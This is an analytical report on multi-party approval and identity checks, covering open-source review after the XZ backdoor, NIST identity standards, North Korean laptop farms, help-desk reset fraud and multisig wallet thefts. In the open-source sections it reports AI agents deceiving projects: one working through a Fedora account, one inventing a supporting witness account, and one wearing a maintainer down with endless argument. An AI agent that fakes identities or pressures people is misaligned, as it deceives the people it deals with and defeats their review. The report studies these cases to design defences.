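Fedora already had a policy that makes human contributors fully accountable for their AI-assisted work. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* notes that the policy had no way to apply to a stolen account. If the contributor's story is true, the policy could hold only the victim of the theft accountable.

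### What a good record proves

These accounts deceived people in different ways. Those that pressured Collin probably did not belong to separate people, the agent's witness had no person behind it, and the Fedora account had a real owner who may not have been using it. Checking each account's history would have quickly exposed the agent's witness and raised some doubt about the complaints to Collin. At Fedora, the same check would have reassured people, because the history belonged to a genuine contributor.

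A good record is evidence about identity only if the person who earned it still controls the account, and if a dishonest person would not do so much honest work. The first assumption may have been false at Fedora. The second was false for Tan, who wrote over 500 patches across several projects. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight of his commits to XZ were malicious, all of them in 2024. Until then he had mostly been a helpful contributor, and anyone who reviewed his record in 2023 would have concluded that he was one.

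The second assumption depends on honest work taking a lot of effort. A good record discourages misbehavior because the account's owner would lose it, and Tan's took 29 months to build. But most of what he contributed to XZ was documentation and translation rather than code, and Przymus and Durieux suspect that he produced the translations with automatic tools or copied them from other projects. They expect language models to make this kind of work even easier. The Fedora agent did the job poorly, but its fixes and answers to reviewers were already good enough to pass for a keen beginner's for a while. A more capable agent might earn a good reputation on many projects at once. If so, a year of small, correct contributions will be much weaker evidence about an account than it was in 2021.

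### Choosing who reviews

One remedy is for the project, rather than the author, to choose the reviewer. An attacker then can't use a second account to approve their own change unless the project has already accepted that account as a reviewer.

Suppose a project has five reviewers and an attacker controls one of them. If authors choose their own reviewer, the attacker's harmful changes get through every time. If the project assigns one at random, each change has a one in five chance of going to the false reviewer. If two of the five must approve, the false reviewer cannot approve a harmful change alone, provided the honest ones do their job. But under random assignment of a single reviewer, an attacker who can withdraw and resubmit a change has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting the false reviewer within ten attempts. The project can prevent this by keeping the first reviewer on any resubmission.

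*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes certified collections of software in which several parties review each component, so that no single maintainer has to be trusted. This would help, but it needs reviewers, and XZ had none to assign after relying on one developer for over a decade. Under a two-maintainer rule in 2023, the two would have been Collin and Tan. That might still have helped, since Tan put the backdoor into releases he prepared himself, and Collin would have had to approve them. But it is doubtful that Collin would have spotted it, because the two had worked together for two years by then and Tan had taken some care to disguise the code.

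Assigning a reviewer also doesn't protect him from being worn down. The Anaconda maintainer was a real person with the right objection, but he still gave in. An agent can produce another page of argument with almost no effort, while the maintainer has to spend part of his evening reading it. It would be sensible to pass any long dispute to a colleague who has taken no part in it, and to let maintainers close a proposal without answering every point.

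### Counting only people with standing

A project can also count approvals only from accounts with an established record in it. This rule would have excluded the agent's witness, and it makes invented supporters take much more work to create. It would not have stopped Tan, who had more standing than almost anyone by 2023, and it would have helped whoever controlled the Fedora account.

The age of an account is a poor substitute for a developer's standing. Przymus and Durieux found that 24 developers were active in XZ in the second half of 2023, when the feature that the backdoor needed was added. Nineteen had accounts from before 2021. A rule against newer accounts would have excluded the developer who contributed the feature, but also four others, and the study gives no reason to think that all of them were dishonest.

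Projects should also listen to people who aren't established members. In the AISI case, a bystander was the first to recognize what the change was, and a project that listened only to established members might have missed the warning. If a stranger claims that a change contains malware, a maintainer can check by examining the code, and a false claim wastes only some time. But if a stranger reports finding nothing wrong, the maintainer has nothing to check. A project can therefore reasonably accept objections from anyone but approvals from only a few people. Rivals and cranks could then delay honest changes with false alarms, but a delay usually does less harm than a backdoor.

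### Protecting the login

On 11 June Fedora's developers argued about two-factor login, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Daniel Berrangé, a Red Hat engineer, pointed out on Fedora's mailing list that they had last discussed making it compulsory after the XZ attack. As far as he remembered, that discussion led only to a line in the documentation saying that packagers with especially wide access "should" turn it on. GitHub has required two-factor login since 2023.

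The opponents mostly agreed with the goal. Michael Catanzaro, who uses two-factor login for nearly everything else, said that Fedora's version didn't work properly with his desktop software and that he couldn't turn it off without an administrator's help. Some packagers had responded to an earlier proposal by saying they would leave rather than comply. Others keep the password and the second factor in the same database, which removes much of the protection. Berrangé replied that nobody would fix the problems until there was a deadline. Williamson thought attacks were now common enough to justify a requirement even if the user experience was bad, and that seems right for people who can send software straight to users' machines.

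The requirement would not have covered everything in this case, because much of the activity took place in the bug tracker, which has separate accounts and may not support two-factor login. A fake login site can also take a code that a user enters from their phone and pass it to the real site. Hardware login keys are designed to prevent this, and some developers wanted Fedora to support them. Login protection helps only against account theft. Tan and the AISI agent used their own accounts, and so did the Fedora contributor if he was running the agent himself.

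### Newcomers and pseudonyms

All these rules make it harder for honest strangers to contribute, and open-source projects depend on strangers. Przymus and Durieux describe how maintainers may drive away helpful newcomers and slow the project if they scrutinise them too closely, but may let in an attacker if they don't. The attack on XZ worked because the project was short of people. A rule that left it with even fewer would have made Collin more tired and readier to accept help from another attacker like Tan.

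It is therefore better to restrict powers than participation. Anyone can still send a change, comment or report a fault. Newcomers have to wait before their approvals count or they can publish a release, but this is a small burden for most of them, because hardly anyone joins a project to approve other people's work in the first week. The wait is harder on a small project that urgently needs a second maintainer. Such a project might do better to recruit someone already known elsewhere, as XZ did after the attack, when a long-standing contributor to a Linux distribution took the role.

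Requiring legal names would be a much greater burden on contributors. Some have employers who would object, live under governments that watch them, or have been harassed before. The matplotlib maintainer's experience suggests that refusing a change can bring personal attacks, which do more damage to people who work under their own names. A proof that two accounts belong to two people, without naming either, would be far less intrusive and would have made the complaints to Collin harder to fake. But it wouldn't have exposed Tan, who needed only one account to write the backdoor. A passport check might have revealed his name, if the passport was genuine, but Collin would probably still have made him a maintainer because his work was good.

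## False hires and help-desk resets: testing the NIST identity standard

An open-source project may never learn who its contributors are, but an employer can ask for a passport and issues the accounts itself. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, revised July 2025) cover identity proofing at enrolment and authentication at each login. NIST wrote them for US federal agencies, but anyone can adopt them, and they are a reasonable measure of good practice.

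Two kinds of fraud show the strengths and limits of the NIST identity standard. North Korean IT workers have taken jobs at US companies under other people's names, which is a failure of identity proofing. Callers posing as employees have persuaded help desks to reset those employees' logins, which makes the strength of the original login irrelevant.

### Three levels of proofing and of login

The proofing scale in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* runs from IAL1 to IAL3. A separate scale for authentication runs from AAL1 to AAL3.

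| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One piece of evidence, with face comparison optional; can be remote | One factor, such as a password |
| 2 | Stronger evidence, and proof that it belongs to the applicant; can be remote | Two factors, with a phishing-resistant option on offer |
| 3 | The same evidence as level 2, but on site with a trained agent, and the issuer keeps a biometric sample | Two factors, phishing-resistant, using a key that cannot leave its hardware |

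A factor is something the user knows, has or is, such as a password, a device or a fingerprint. An organisation chooses the two levels separately, so it can give a very secure login to somebody whose identity it has barely checked.

NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. An employee ID card can count as fair, and a driving licence usually counts as strong. A passport with a chip can count as superior because the issuing government signs the chip's data and software can verify the signature. IAL2 requires one superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair. The applicant must then show that the evidence is hers, for example by comparing her face with the photograph, entering a code posted to her recorded address, or logging in to an account linked to the evidence.

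At IAL3 the applicant must go to a site that the issuer controls. The agent can be in the room or watch by video through the issuer's own kiosk, but not through the applicant's laptop and camera. An agent in the room must look for putty, glue or other unnatural material on the applicant's face or fingers. The issuer keeps a biometric sample and hands over the first login device in person. If the handover is on a later day, the issuer first compares the person collecting the device with the stored sample.

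### What a remote check has to catch

A remote check usually involves a photograph of a document, a selfie and a test that the selfie comes from a live person. NIST sets separate error limits for each. Document-inspection software may accept at most 10% of forgeries and reject at most 10% of genuine documents. Face matching may wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and fail to match the right person at most once in 100. The liveness test must let through fewer than 7% of presentation attacks, such as masks and photographs.

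NIST sets no such limit for injected video, which never passes in front of the camera. Instead, it requires the issuer to look for signs of a virtual camera, an emulated phone or a phone with its built-in restrictions removed, and to examine every image for traces of forgery. The issuer must test its software on known forgeries and disclose how many it misses. On a live video call, the agent must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of her face. NIST acknowledges that all remote proofing is vulnerable to these attacks to some degree and that liveness checks do not stop all of them. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added the detection of injection attacks to its programme.

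These limits protect against different frauds, and an impostor normally has to beat only one of them:

| What the impostor presents | Check he has to beat |
| --- | --- |
| A forged licence with the victim's details and his own photograph | Document inspection |
| The victim's real licence and his own face | Face matching |
| The victim's real licence and a synthetic video of the victim | Liveness and injection checks |
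| A willing accomplice who enrols under her own name and lends him the account | None |

The forged licence is probably the most important case for employers. It carries the impostor's own photograph, so he passes both the face match and the liveness check. The name, birth date and government number also match official records, because they belong to another real person. An invented identity is easier to catch, since NIST requires the issuer to check these details against an authoritative or credible source at every level.

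### Laptop farms

A North Korean developer who wants a remote job at an American company needs an American identity and must appear to be in the United States. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes how Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv sold stolen US identities to some North Korean workers, who then got jobs at 40 US companies. He pleaded guilty in November 2025, agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million, and was later sentenced to 60 months in prison.

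The workers hid their location with a laptop farm. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *DOJ's Big Win in N. Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (2026), the employer sends a company laptop to what it thinks is the new employee's home. An accomplice receives it there and gives the worker remote access, so the worker, who is abroad, appears to connect from an American house.

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona as part of one of the largest of these schemes. According to the Justice Department, the scheme involved 309 US companies and 68 stolen identities and generated more than $17 million in revenue. Fortune (2025) reports that she also filled out identity forms for the workers. In July 2025, a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help and about 1% of the scheme's revenue.

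In April 2026 Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months. Their scheme placed workers at more than 100 US companies, used at least 80 stolen identities and brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Two smaller operators, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, each received 18 months. The Justice Department called theirs the seventh and eighth sentences of US laptop farmers in five months. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* puts the wages in those two cases at $1.2 million and the employers' clean-up costs at more than $1.5 million.

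These figures suggest but do not prove that one operator held several jobs. The Chapman case involved between four and five companies for every stolen identity, so many of the identities must have been used at more than one company, either at once or in turn. But the prosecutors counted companies and identities, not workers. One developer may have used several names, or several developers may have shared one.

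These prosecutions concerned wages rather than approvals, though the Justice Department says such workers have also stolen their employers' confidential data and used it for extortion. A false hire gets whatever powers come with the job, and software developers routinely approve each other's changes. An operator with two false identities at one company could therefore provide both approvals under a two-person rule.

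### How well remote checks work

The best public evidence on remote checks comes from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, in which the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products. For each measure, the department set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal.

The results for documents were poor. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that testers tried seven products on licences from Maryland and California and on forgeries from a government laboratory. Only one product met the thresholds for both catching forgeries and accepting genuine documents. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of forgeries. If forged and genuine licences are equally common among those checked, a licence that passes this second product has about a 12% chance of being forged.

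The worst product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a forgery as a genuine document.

NIST's 10% limits come from an earlier round of the same programme. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* explains that the department tested 12 document products, found that results varied with the state that issued the licence and the phone that photographed it, and recommended products with error rates below 10%. The department withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters. Vemury, a department official, said only that the error rates were "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*.

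Face matching did much better. Ten of the 16 products in Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* met every threshold, though three rejected more than half of genuine users. The median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor belonged to the same demographic group as the victim, and only seven of the 16 kept that rate acceptable. This higher rate is the relevant one because a criminal with dozens of stolen identities can pick one that roughly fits his sex, age and appearance.

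Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers six active liveness products, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones, which only analyse the image. Three of the active products and one of the passive ones met the threshold for stopping attacks. The best passive product let through 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of real users. The tests used presentation attacks, so a good score is little evidence that a product would stop injected video.

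### Which level would have stopped the false hires?

IAL1 would have stopped some invented identities but few stolen ones. It accepts a single piece of evidence, and an impostor can pass as its owner just by returning a code sent to a phone number.

How well IAL2 works depends a lot on how the employer carries it out. If the employer checks photographs of documents with software that just meets NIST's limit, one forgery in ten gets through. That check would stop most individual applications, but the operators behind these schemes applied to a great many companies. A worker who tries ten employers with equally good and independent checks has a 65% chance of getting past at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A rejected applicant can also improve his forgery before the next attempt.

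A passport chip makes IAL2 much stronger. The forger cannot replace the photograph on it without invalidating the government's digital signature, so the employer compares the applicant with the true owner's photograph. The forger then needs the victim's real passport and a convincing synthetic video of the victim that gets past the injection checks. A code posted to the victim's recorded address would be another obstacle, although NIST warns that relatives can intercept such letters and criminals can have mail forwarded.

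NIST also requires the issuer to notify the applicant at a validated address after proofing. If the identity is stolen, the message should reach the victim, who could report the fraud. This might be one of the cheaper ways to catch a false hire, so long as the employer takes the address from an independent record and not from the application form. Similarly, before shipping a laptop, a company can ask why it should go to an address with no connection to the person named on the licence. The question is reasonable, although many honest people have just moved.

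IAL3 would probably have stopped most of these schemes as they were run, because a worker in another country could not have appeared in person. He could have sent an American accomplice with a forged licence, but 80 stolen identities would require 80 appearances before an agent, either by many accomplices or by a few who appeared repeatedly. NIST allows, but does not require, an issuer to compare each new face with those it already holds. The search must wrongly flag no more than one applicant in 1,000, and a person has to review the match before the issuer refuses anyone. A company that enrols 5,000 people could expect up to five false alarms, which seems acceptable for catching one person under two names. The search would not reveal that an applicant also works for another company.

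Even IAL3 proves only who attended the enrolment. An accomplice can pass it under her own name, take the laptop home and let somebody else do the work. In *Can I see some ID?* (Rockel, 2024), Franz Gilbert of the consulting firm Deloitte explains that a company needs to know that the person it interviewed is the one who got the badge and the one at the keyboard four months later. The company could compare face images from all three occasions, but some jurisdictions restrict the storage and comparison of biometric data. Asking remote staff to occasionally bring their laptops to an office is a cruder check that would catch some of the same frauds.

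### How a key recognises the real site

Once the right person has enrolled, cryptography solves the problem of login unusually well. A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly. A passkey works in much the same way but can be stored on a phone or laptop. Both can use WebAuthn, a standard for logging in to websites.

When the finance director registers a key with her bank, the key creates a pair of numbers for the bank's site. It keeps one, the private key, and sends the other, the public key, to the bank. A login then works as follows:

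1. The bank's server sends her browser a challenge, which is a random number that it will not use again.
2. The browser passes the challenge to her security key, along with the web address of the site it is actually connected to.
3. She touches the key and enters a PIN or presents a fingerprint. The key checks these locally.
4. The key finds the private key that belongs to that web address and uses it to sign a message that covers both the challenge and the site's identity.
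5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and confirms that the message contains its own address and the challenge it has just sent.

Suppose an attacker builds a perfect copy of a bank's site at a slightly different address and lures a customer to it. The attacker can get a challenge from the real bank and forward it to the customer's browser. But the browser passes the false address to the customer's security key, which holds no private key for that address. The main advantage is that the customer does not have to notice the misspelling. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance.

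A six-digit code from a phone isn't tied to a particular site, so a fake page can pass it on to the real one. NIST therefore doesn't count any login that relies on typing in a code as phishing-resistant, however the user receives the code.

A deepfake can't get an attacker through this kind of login, because the bank doesn't check a face or a voice. If the finance director unlocks her key with a fingerprint, the attacker needs both her device and a copy of her fingerprint. NIST forbids voice comparison for authentication and allows other biometrics only with a physical device. An impostor could still persuade her to log in and make the payment herself, as happened to the Arup worker.

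Unlike hardware keys, many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, so a user who loses her phone can carry on with a new one. An attacker who takes over that account can also get the private key onto his own phone. NIST accepts these passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3, where the private key has to stay inside protected hardware. A synchronised passkey is still a large improvement on a password and a typed code for most logins, but a separate device seems worth the inconvenience for the few people who can release $2 million.

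### Asking for the password

People lose their keys and forget their PINs, so they need a way to recover their accounts. An attacker who cannot copy the finance director's key may be able to recover her account by impersonating her on the phone. Todd McKinnon, chief executive of the identity company Okta, told Rockel in 2024 that stronger logins had pushed attackers toward this tactic.

A lawsuit filed in July 2025 by Clorox, the American bleach maker, describes an especially simple example. Hackers got into the company's network in August 2023, and the disruption led to product shortages. Clorox blamed Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, and put the damage at $380 million. Much of what follows is Clorox's account.

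Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the complaint alleges the attacker called the help desk, asked for credentials and got them with "no authentication questions asked". Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which the caller says he has no password and the agent offers him one. The caller still needed the second factor. *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its "service desk" vendor* reports that he told the agent it was on his old phone, and the agent reset it after a short hold. Later that day he called again as a second employee, who worked in IT security, and the same approach worked on several agents.

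A cloned voice would have added very little, since a contractor's help-desk staff don't know what most employees sound like.

3DTested's *IT provider sued after it simply handed the credentials to hackers* describes the procedure the agents were supposed to follow. An employee who could not use the self-service tool had to give a username and a manager's name, and the reset would trigger emails to the employee and the supervisor. The questions were weak protection even if agents asked them, because an attacker can often find a manager's name on a networking site. The email to the supervisor was better protection, since the attacker did not control that mailbox. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work, which it had performed reasonably, and that Clorox was blaming it for Clorox's own failures.

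The British retailer Marks and Spencer expected to lose about £300 million in profit from a cyberattack in April 2025. In July, its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company has published much less than Clorox about what was said and which checks failed, so the case confirms that impersonation is dangerous but is less useful for judging any particular reset procedure.

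### Why the reset sets the limit

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating the finance director's login and a 1 in 10 chance of talking the help desk into a reset. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10.1%. Making the login ten times harder to defeat reduces this to 10.0%, while halving the help desk's error rate reduces it to about 5.1%. A company can therefore buy everyone a hardware key and be hardly any safer if its help desk is still easy to fool.

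NIST's rules for recovery are stricter than the procedure at Clorox. NIST lists four ways to recover an account: a code the user saved beforehand, a code sent to an address on file, a code sent to a trusted associate, and repeating part of the identity proofing. An issuer may add its own method, including a conversation with a help-desk agent, but must justify it with a risk analysis. The issuer must also notify the user of every recovery and support at least two notification addresses. At AAL3, it must send one notice by post. A thief who controls the user's email can't delete a letter, but the letter will usually arrive too late to stop a payment.

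The strongest recovery rule applies only to people who enrolled in person. If the holder of an AAL3 account enrolled at IAL3, the issuer must compare whoever is trying to recover the account with the biometric sample it took on site. If the holder enrolled remotely, the weaker AAL2 recovery rules apply, even if the company has posted them a hardware key that meets AAL3. This is perhaps the best argument for enrolling approvers in person, because the help desk can check a later recovery request against the face image or fingerprint taken at enrolment.

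A two-approver rule has an extra weakness if both approvers use the same help desk. At Clorox, one caller allegedly obtained two people's accounts in a day. If those two people had been the treasurer and the finance director, the caller could have supplied both approvals. Adding a third approver who uses the same help desk gives little protection, because the same attack could work on all three.

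Recovery through a trusted associate has a similar problem. The finance director might naturally nominate the treasurer, since she works with him and trusts him. But a recovery code sent to him gives him part of what he needs to take over her account and approve his own payments. Approvers should nominate people outside their own approval group.

A company can also separate logging in from approving. After a reset, the finance director could read her email at once but would have to wait, say, three days before her approvals counted. The other approvers would get a notice immediately, and an administrator could restore her approval rights sooner if she came to the office with her passport. The delay would be annoying after a lost key and would sometimes leave a company short of approvers. Such delays should be fairly rare if each approver has two hardware keys and keeps one in a safe. NIST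 encourages users to have at least two means of authentication for the same reason.

### Who pays for stronger checks

Much of the burden of better proofing falls on honest people. NIST allows a remote check to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and fail to match up to 1% of genuine faces. If a check has those error rates, its liveness test rejects 5% of real users, and the errors are independent, about 15% of honest applicants fail at the first attempt. Most can probably try again or have a person review the result, but reviews take staff time, and a tired reviewer may start approving people without checking them carefully.

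Some people will keep failing identity proofing because they don't have the documents. NIST's examples include people without a home or a bank account, people with disabilities, older people, and victims of identity theft or natural disasters. For IAL1 and IAL2, NIST recommends using trusted referees, who are staff trained to consider unusual evidence, and lets applicants bring someone to vouch for them. These provisions also give impostors another chance to deceive staff with a sympathetic story, so NIST requires training in the signs of social engineering and a written record of each decision.

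In-person proofing adds travel and delay, and is hardest on people who live far from an office or cannot easily leave home. Mailed codes are an alternative at IAL2, but they are also slow. NIST lets a mailed code stay valid for 21 days within the contiguous United States, compared with ten minutes for a code sent by phone. At IAL3, the issuer also holds biometric samples, and an employee can't replace a leaked fingerprint as she would a password.

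The burden of IAL3 depends on how many people have to go through it. Requiring it of every remote employee might exclude good candidates and slow hiring considerably, but requiring it only of the five people who can approve large payments would take perhaps five train journeys. An employer could reasonably hire at IAL2 and ask for an in-person check before giving anyone the power to approve, much as an open-source project might let newcomers contribute before their reviews count.

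Even in-person enrolment and the best hardware keys would not stop the finance director from lending her key and PIN to the treasurer, or both of them from believing the same forged invoice. A strong key shows that somebody who had the device and could unlock it was there when the approval went through, but not whether that person reached her own decision.

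## Multi-signature wallets: separate keys without independent judgement

A multi-signature wallet, or multisig, applies multi-party approval to cryptocurrency. The owner of an ordinary wallet spends from it by signing with one secret key, much like the private key inside a hardware login key. A multisig has n keys, and its software releases money only when k of them have signed the same transaction. Once the transaction is on the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, usually nobody can reverse it.

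Multisigs are an unusually good test of multi-party approval because the ledger shows how much left a wallet and when, and victims often publish explanations. A company that loses money to ordinary payment fraud can keep most of the details private. However, thefts that a multisig prevents are rarely reported, so we can learn from the published cases how the approval rule fails, but very little about how often.

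In each case, it helps to compare k with the effective number of approvers, which is the smallest number of separate people, companies, computers or suppliers that an attacker must take over or deceive to get k signatures. The two numbers are equal if the key-holders have nothing in common.

### Ronin: five keys, one intrusion

Sky Mavis, the company behind the video game Axie Infinity, ran a blockchain called Ronin. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which held their deposits. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, servers that each held a key.

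On 23 March 2022 an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at about $622 million. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, traces the theft to one employee who fell for a spear-phishing attack, a deceptive message written for a particular target. The attacker used that employee's access to get into Sky Mavis's systems, which held four keys.

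The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, a community organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO for help. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so it still worked three months later.

| Who held the keys | Keys | Signatures available from inside Sky Mavis |
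| --- | --- | --- |
| Sky Mavis | 4 | 4 |
| Axie DAO | 1 | 1, through the old permission |
| Other validators | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5, exactly the threshold |

Although the threshold was five signatures, the attacker had to compromise only one company. If somebody had revoked the permission in December, the same intrusion would have produced only four signatures, and the attacker would have had to compromise a second party to steal the money. Even then, two compromises would have been enough to reach the threshold, because one company held four of the keys.

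It is also doubtful that any person looked at the withdrawals. Sky Mavis promised that its new bridge would not release such sums "without human interaction", which suggests that the old one did. The company also had no proper system for tracking large outflows, and didn't discover the theft until six days later, on 29 March. According to Ronin, the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

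The developers quickly raised the threshold from five to eight, the news site CryptoSlate reported. With the permission gone, an attacker who got all of Sky Mavis's keys would need four more. If each of the other validators belonged to a separate organisation, the attacker would have to compromise five organisations, so the effective number would be five. But under the higher threshold, any two server failures can stop all withdrawals. If each of the nine servers is down 5% of the time, independently of the others, withdrawals stop about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.003% under the old rule.

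Sky Mavis also planned to expand from nine validators to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if the new keys go to new organisations and the threshold rises with the number of keys.

### Bybit: a true signature on a false description

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025. Its wallet needed at least three signers, according to the security firm NCC Group, and the attacker did not steal any of their keys. The signers approved a transaction that appeared to be a routine internal transfer but gave the attacker control of the wallet.

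This was possible because few people can read the code that makes up a transaction. Bybit's signers used a website run by a supplier, Safe, to prepare transactions and describe them in ordinary terms. But the signature applies to the code rather than the description, so somebody who can alter the website can show signers one transaction and submit another for signature.

Bybit hired the forensic firms Sygnia and Verichains, which found that someone had altered the code that Safe's website sent to its users. Bybit had an interest in blaming its supplier, but Safe reached the same conclusion. Safe's own report said that the attackers got in through a compromised machine, which CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* identifies as a Safe developer's. The altered code specifically targeted Bybit's wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise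 Safe developer machine* (2025), so Safe's other customers had little chance of noticing anything wrong. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from the site two minutes after the theft.

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor.

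The wallet required three signatures, but the attacker only had to compromise one supplier. Nothing in the public reports suggests that the signers were impostors, duplicates or accomplices, so the answer to the first three of the four questions is yes. The answer to the fourth is no. Each signer could have made up their own mind, but they all relied on the same page for their facts. Requiring ten signers who used that page would have added very little protection.

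A phishing-resistant login would not have helped either, because the false description came from the real site.

### Failures in 2026

Thieves have continued to target keys and the people who hold them. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security firm CertiK counted $268.2 million in cryptocurrency losses in November 2026, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches. Those figures cover wallets of every kind, including ones that need only one key.

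The simplest multisig failure of the year was at StablR, which issues a digital currency. Its wallet had three keys, but QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline* records that any one of them could create new currency. In May an attacker with one key issued $10 million of it and made about $3 million. A 1-of-3 rule is weaker than a single key because an attacker has three keys to target and needs only one. If each key has an independent 0.1 chance of being stolen, the chance of losing control of the wallet is about 0.27.

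Humanity Protocol, which scans palms to prove that its users are real people, had a better rule but stored its keys badly. In June it lost about $36 million after malware infected a developer's computer. The computer held seven private keys, including three for each of two multisigs. According to the security firm Halborn, an accidental backup during a launch in June 2025 put the keys there, so they may have been on the machine for a year. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Humanity Protocol loses $36 million to employee laptop compromise* notes that such keys are supposed to be spread across several people and devices. The wallet software counted signatures and had no way to detect that all three keys were on one laptop.

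The theft from Drift, a trading platform, is closer to a failure of judgement. On 1 April, Drift lost about $285 million after an attacker took over the administrative powers of its Security Council, a group of five signers. An early analysis by the security firm BlockSec found that phishing or misleading requests had led two of the five to sign harmful instructions. The attacker kept the signatures and used them later.

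Two signatures were enough because Drift had lowered its threshold from three to two a few days before the theft, when it also replaced four of the five signers, according to Rekt's *Drift Protocol*. The research firm Four Pillars calls the change of signers a routine procedure. The new signers seem to have disrupted the attacker's preparations, but he had access to two of the new five within days. In the earlier example of five independent approvers, the chance that at least two gave way was about 0.08. With the same numbers, the chance that at least three give way is only about 0.009, so lowering the threshold may have made the attack roughly nine times as likely to succeed. Drift is also the only case here in which the attacker apparently had to win over as many people as the rule required.

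Chainflip, a service for exchanging currencies, lost about $12 million in November under a much stricter rule. Each of its 150 validators is supposed to hold only part of a signing key, 100 of them must take part in a signature, and the key changes every three days. Yet White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that the transaction that took the money carried a valid signature. Chainflip says it has identified how the key was exposed but has not published its findings. A shared flaw seems much more likely than a thief compromising 100 separate operators within three days for $12 million.

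| Wallet | Signatures required | What the attacker had to compromise or deceive | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ronin | 5 of 9 | One company's systems | 1 |
| Bybit | At least 3 | One supplier's website | 1 |
| Drift | 2 of 5 | Two signers | 2 |
| StablR | 1 of 3 | One key | 1 |
| Humanity Protocol | 3 keys for each multisig | One laptop | 1 |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | Unpublished | Unknown |

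An effective number of one means that the attacker needed to succeed in only one place, however many signatures the rule required. It does not mean that the attack was easy, and breaking into Safe may well have been harder than deceiving two people at Drift.

By far the largest theft of 2026 involved wallets that work without human approvers. Binance, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange, lost $6.34 billion in October. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that exchanges pay ordinary withdrawals from wallets that need no human approval. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the attackers compromised employees' devices and reached an internal service that signs transactions. Binance's *Security Incident Update* reports no evidence that any private key leaked. More keys would have made no difference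 if the same service could use all of them. The FBI again blamed North Korea, which denied it.

### Spreading the keys, the software and the devices

A company can estimate its own effective number by listing everything its signers rely on, such as employers, websites, laptops and device makers, and noting how many keys an attacker could use after compromising each one. If any of these counts reaches k, the effective number is one. Ronin's list would have shown five keys for Sky Mavis, provided that whoever drew it up remembered the old permission.

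If all five signers of a three-of-five wallet read transactions on one website, an attacker who compromises that website can mislead all of them. Splitting the signers between two programs isn't enough, because one program would still serve at least three. With three programs serving two, two and one signers, the attacker has to compromise two suppliers. If each supplier has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the annual risk of an attacker reaching three signers this way falls from 2% to about 0.12%. This assumes that the compromises are independent. The three programs may well share an underlying component, in which case that component belongs on the list too.

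The same reasoning applies to the devices that hold the keys. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 hackers took $116 million from more than 5,200 addresses belonging to people who used Coldcard, one make of hardware wallet. Users of more than 300 Ledger devices lost at least $86 million in another case, and Ledger said the devices appeared to have come from a single reseller in Southeast Asia. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip that copied the owner's secrets and transmitted them (White, *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*). Five signers would be safer buying from different makers and different sellers. They should also create each key on the device that will use it and never copy it to a shared computer, which would have protected Humanity Protocol's multisigs.

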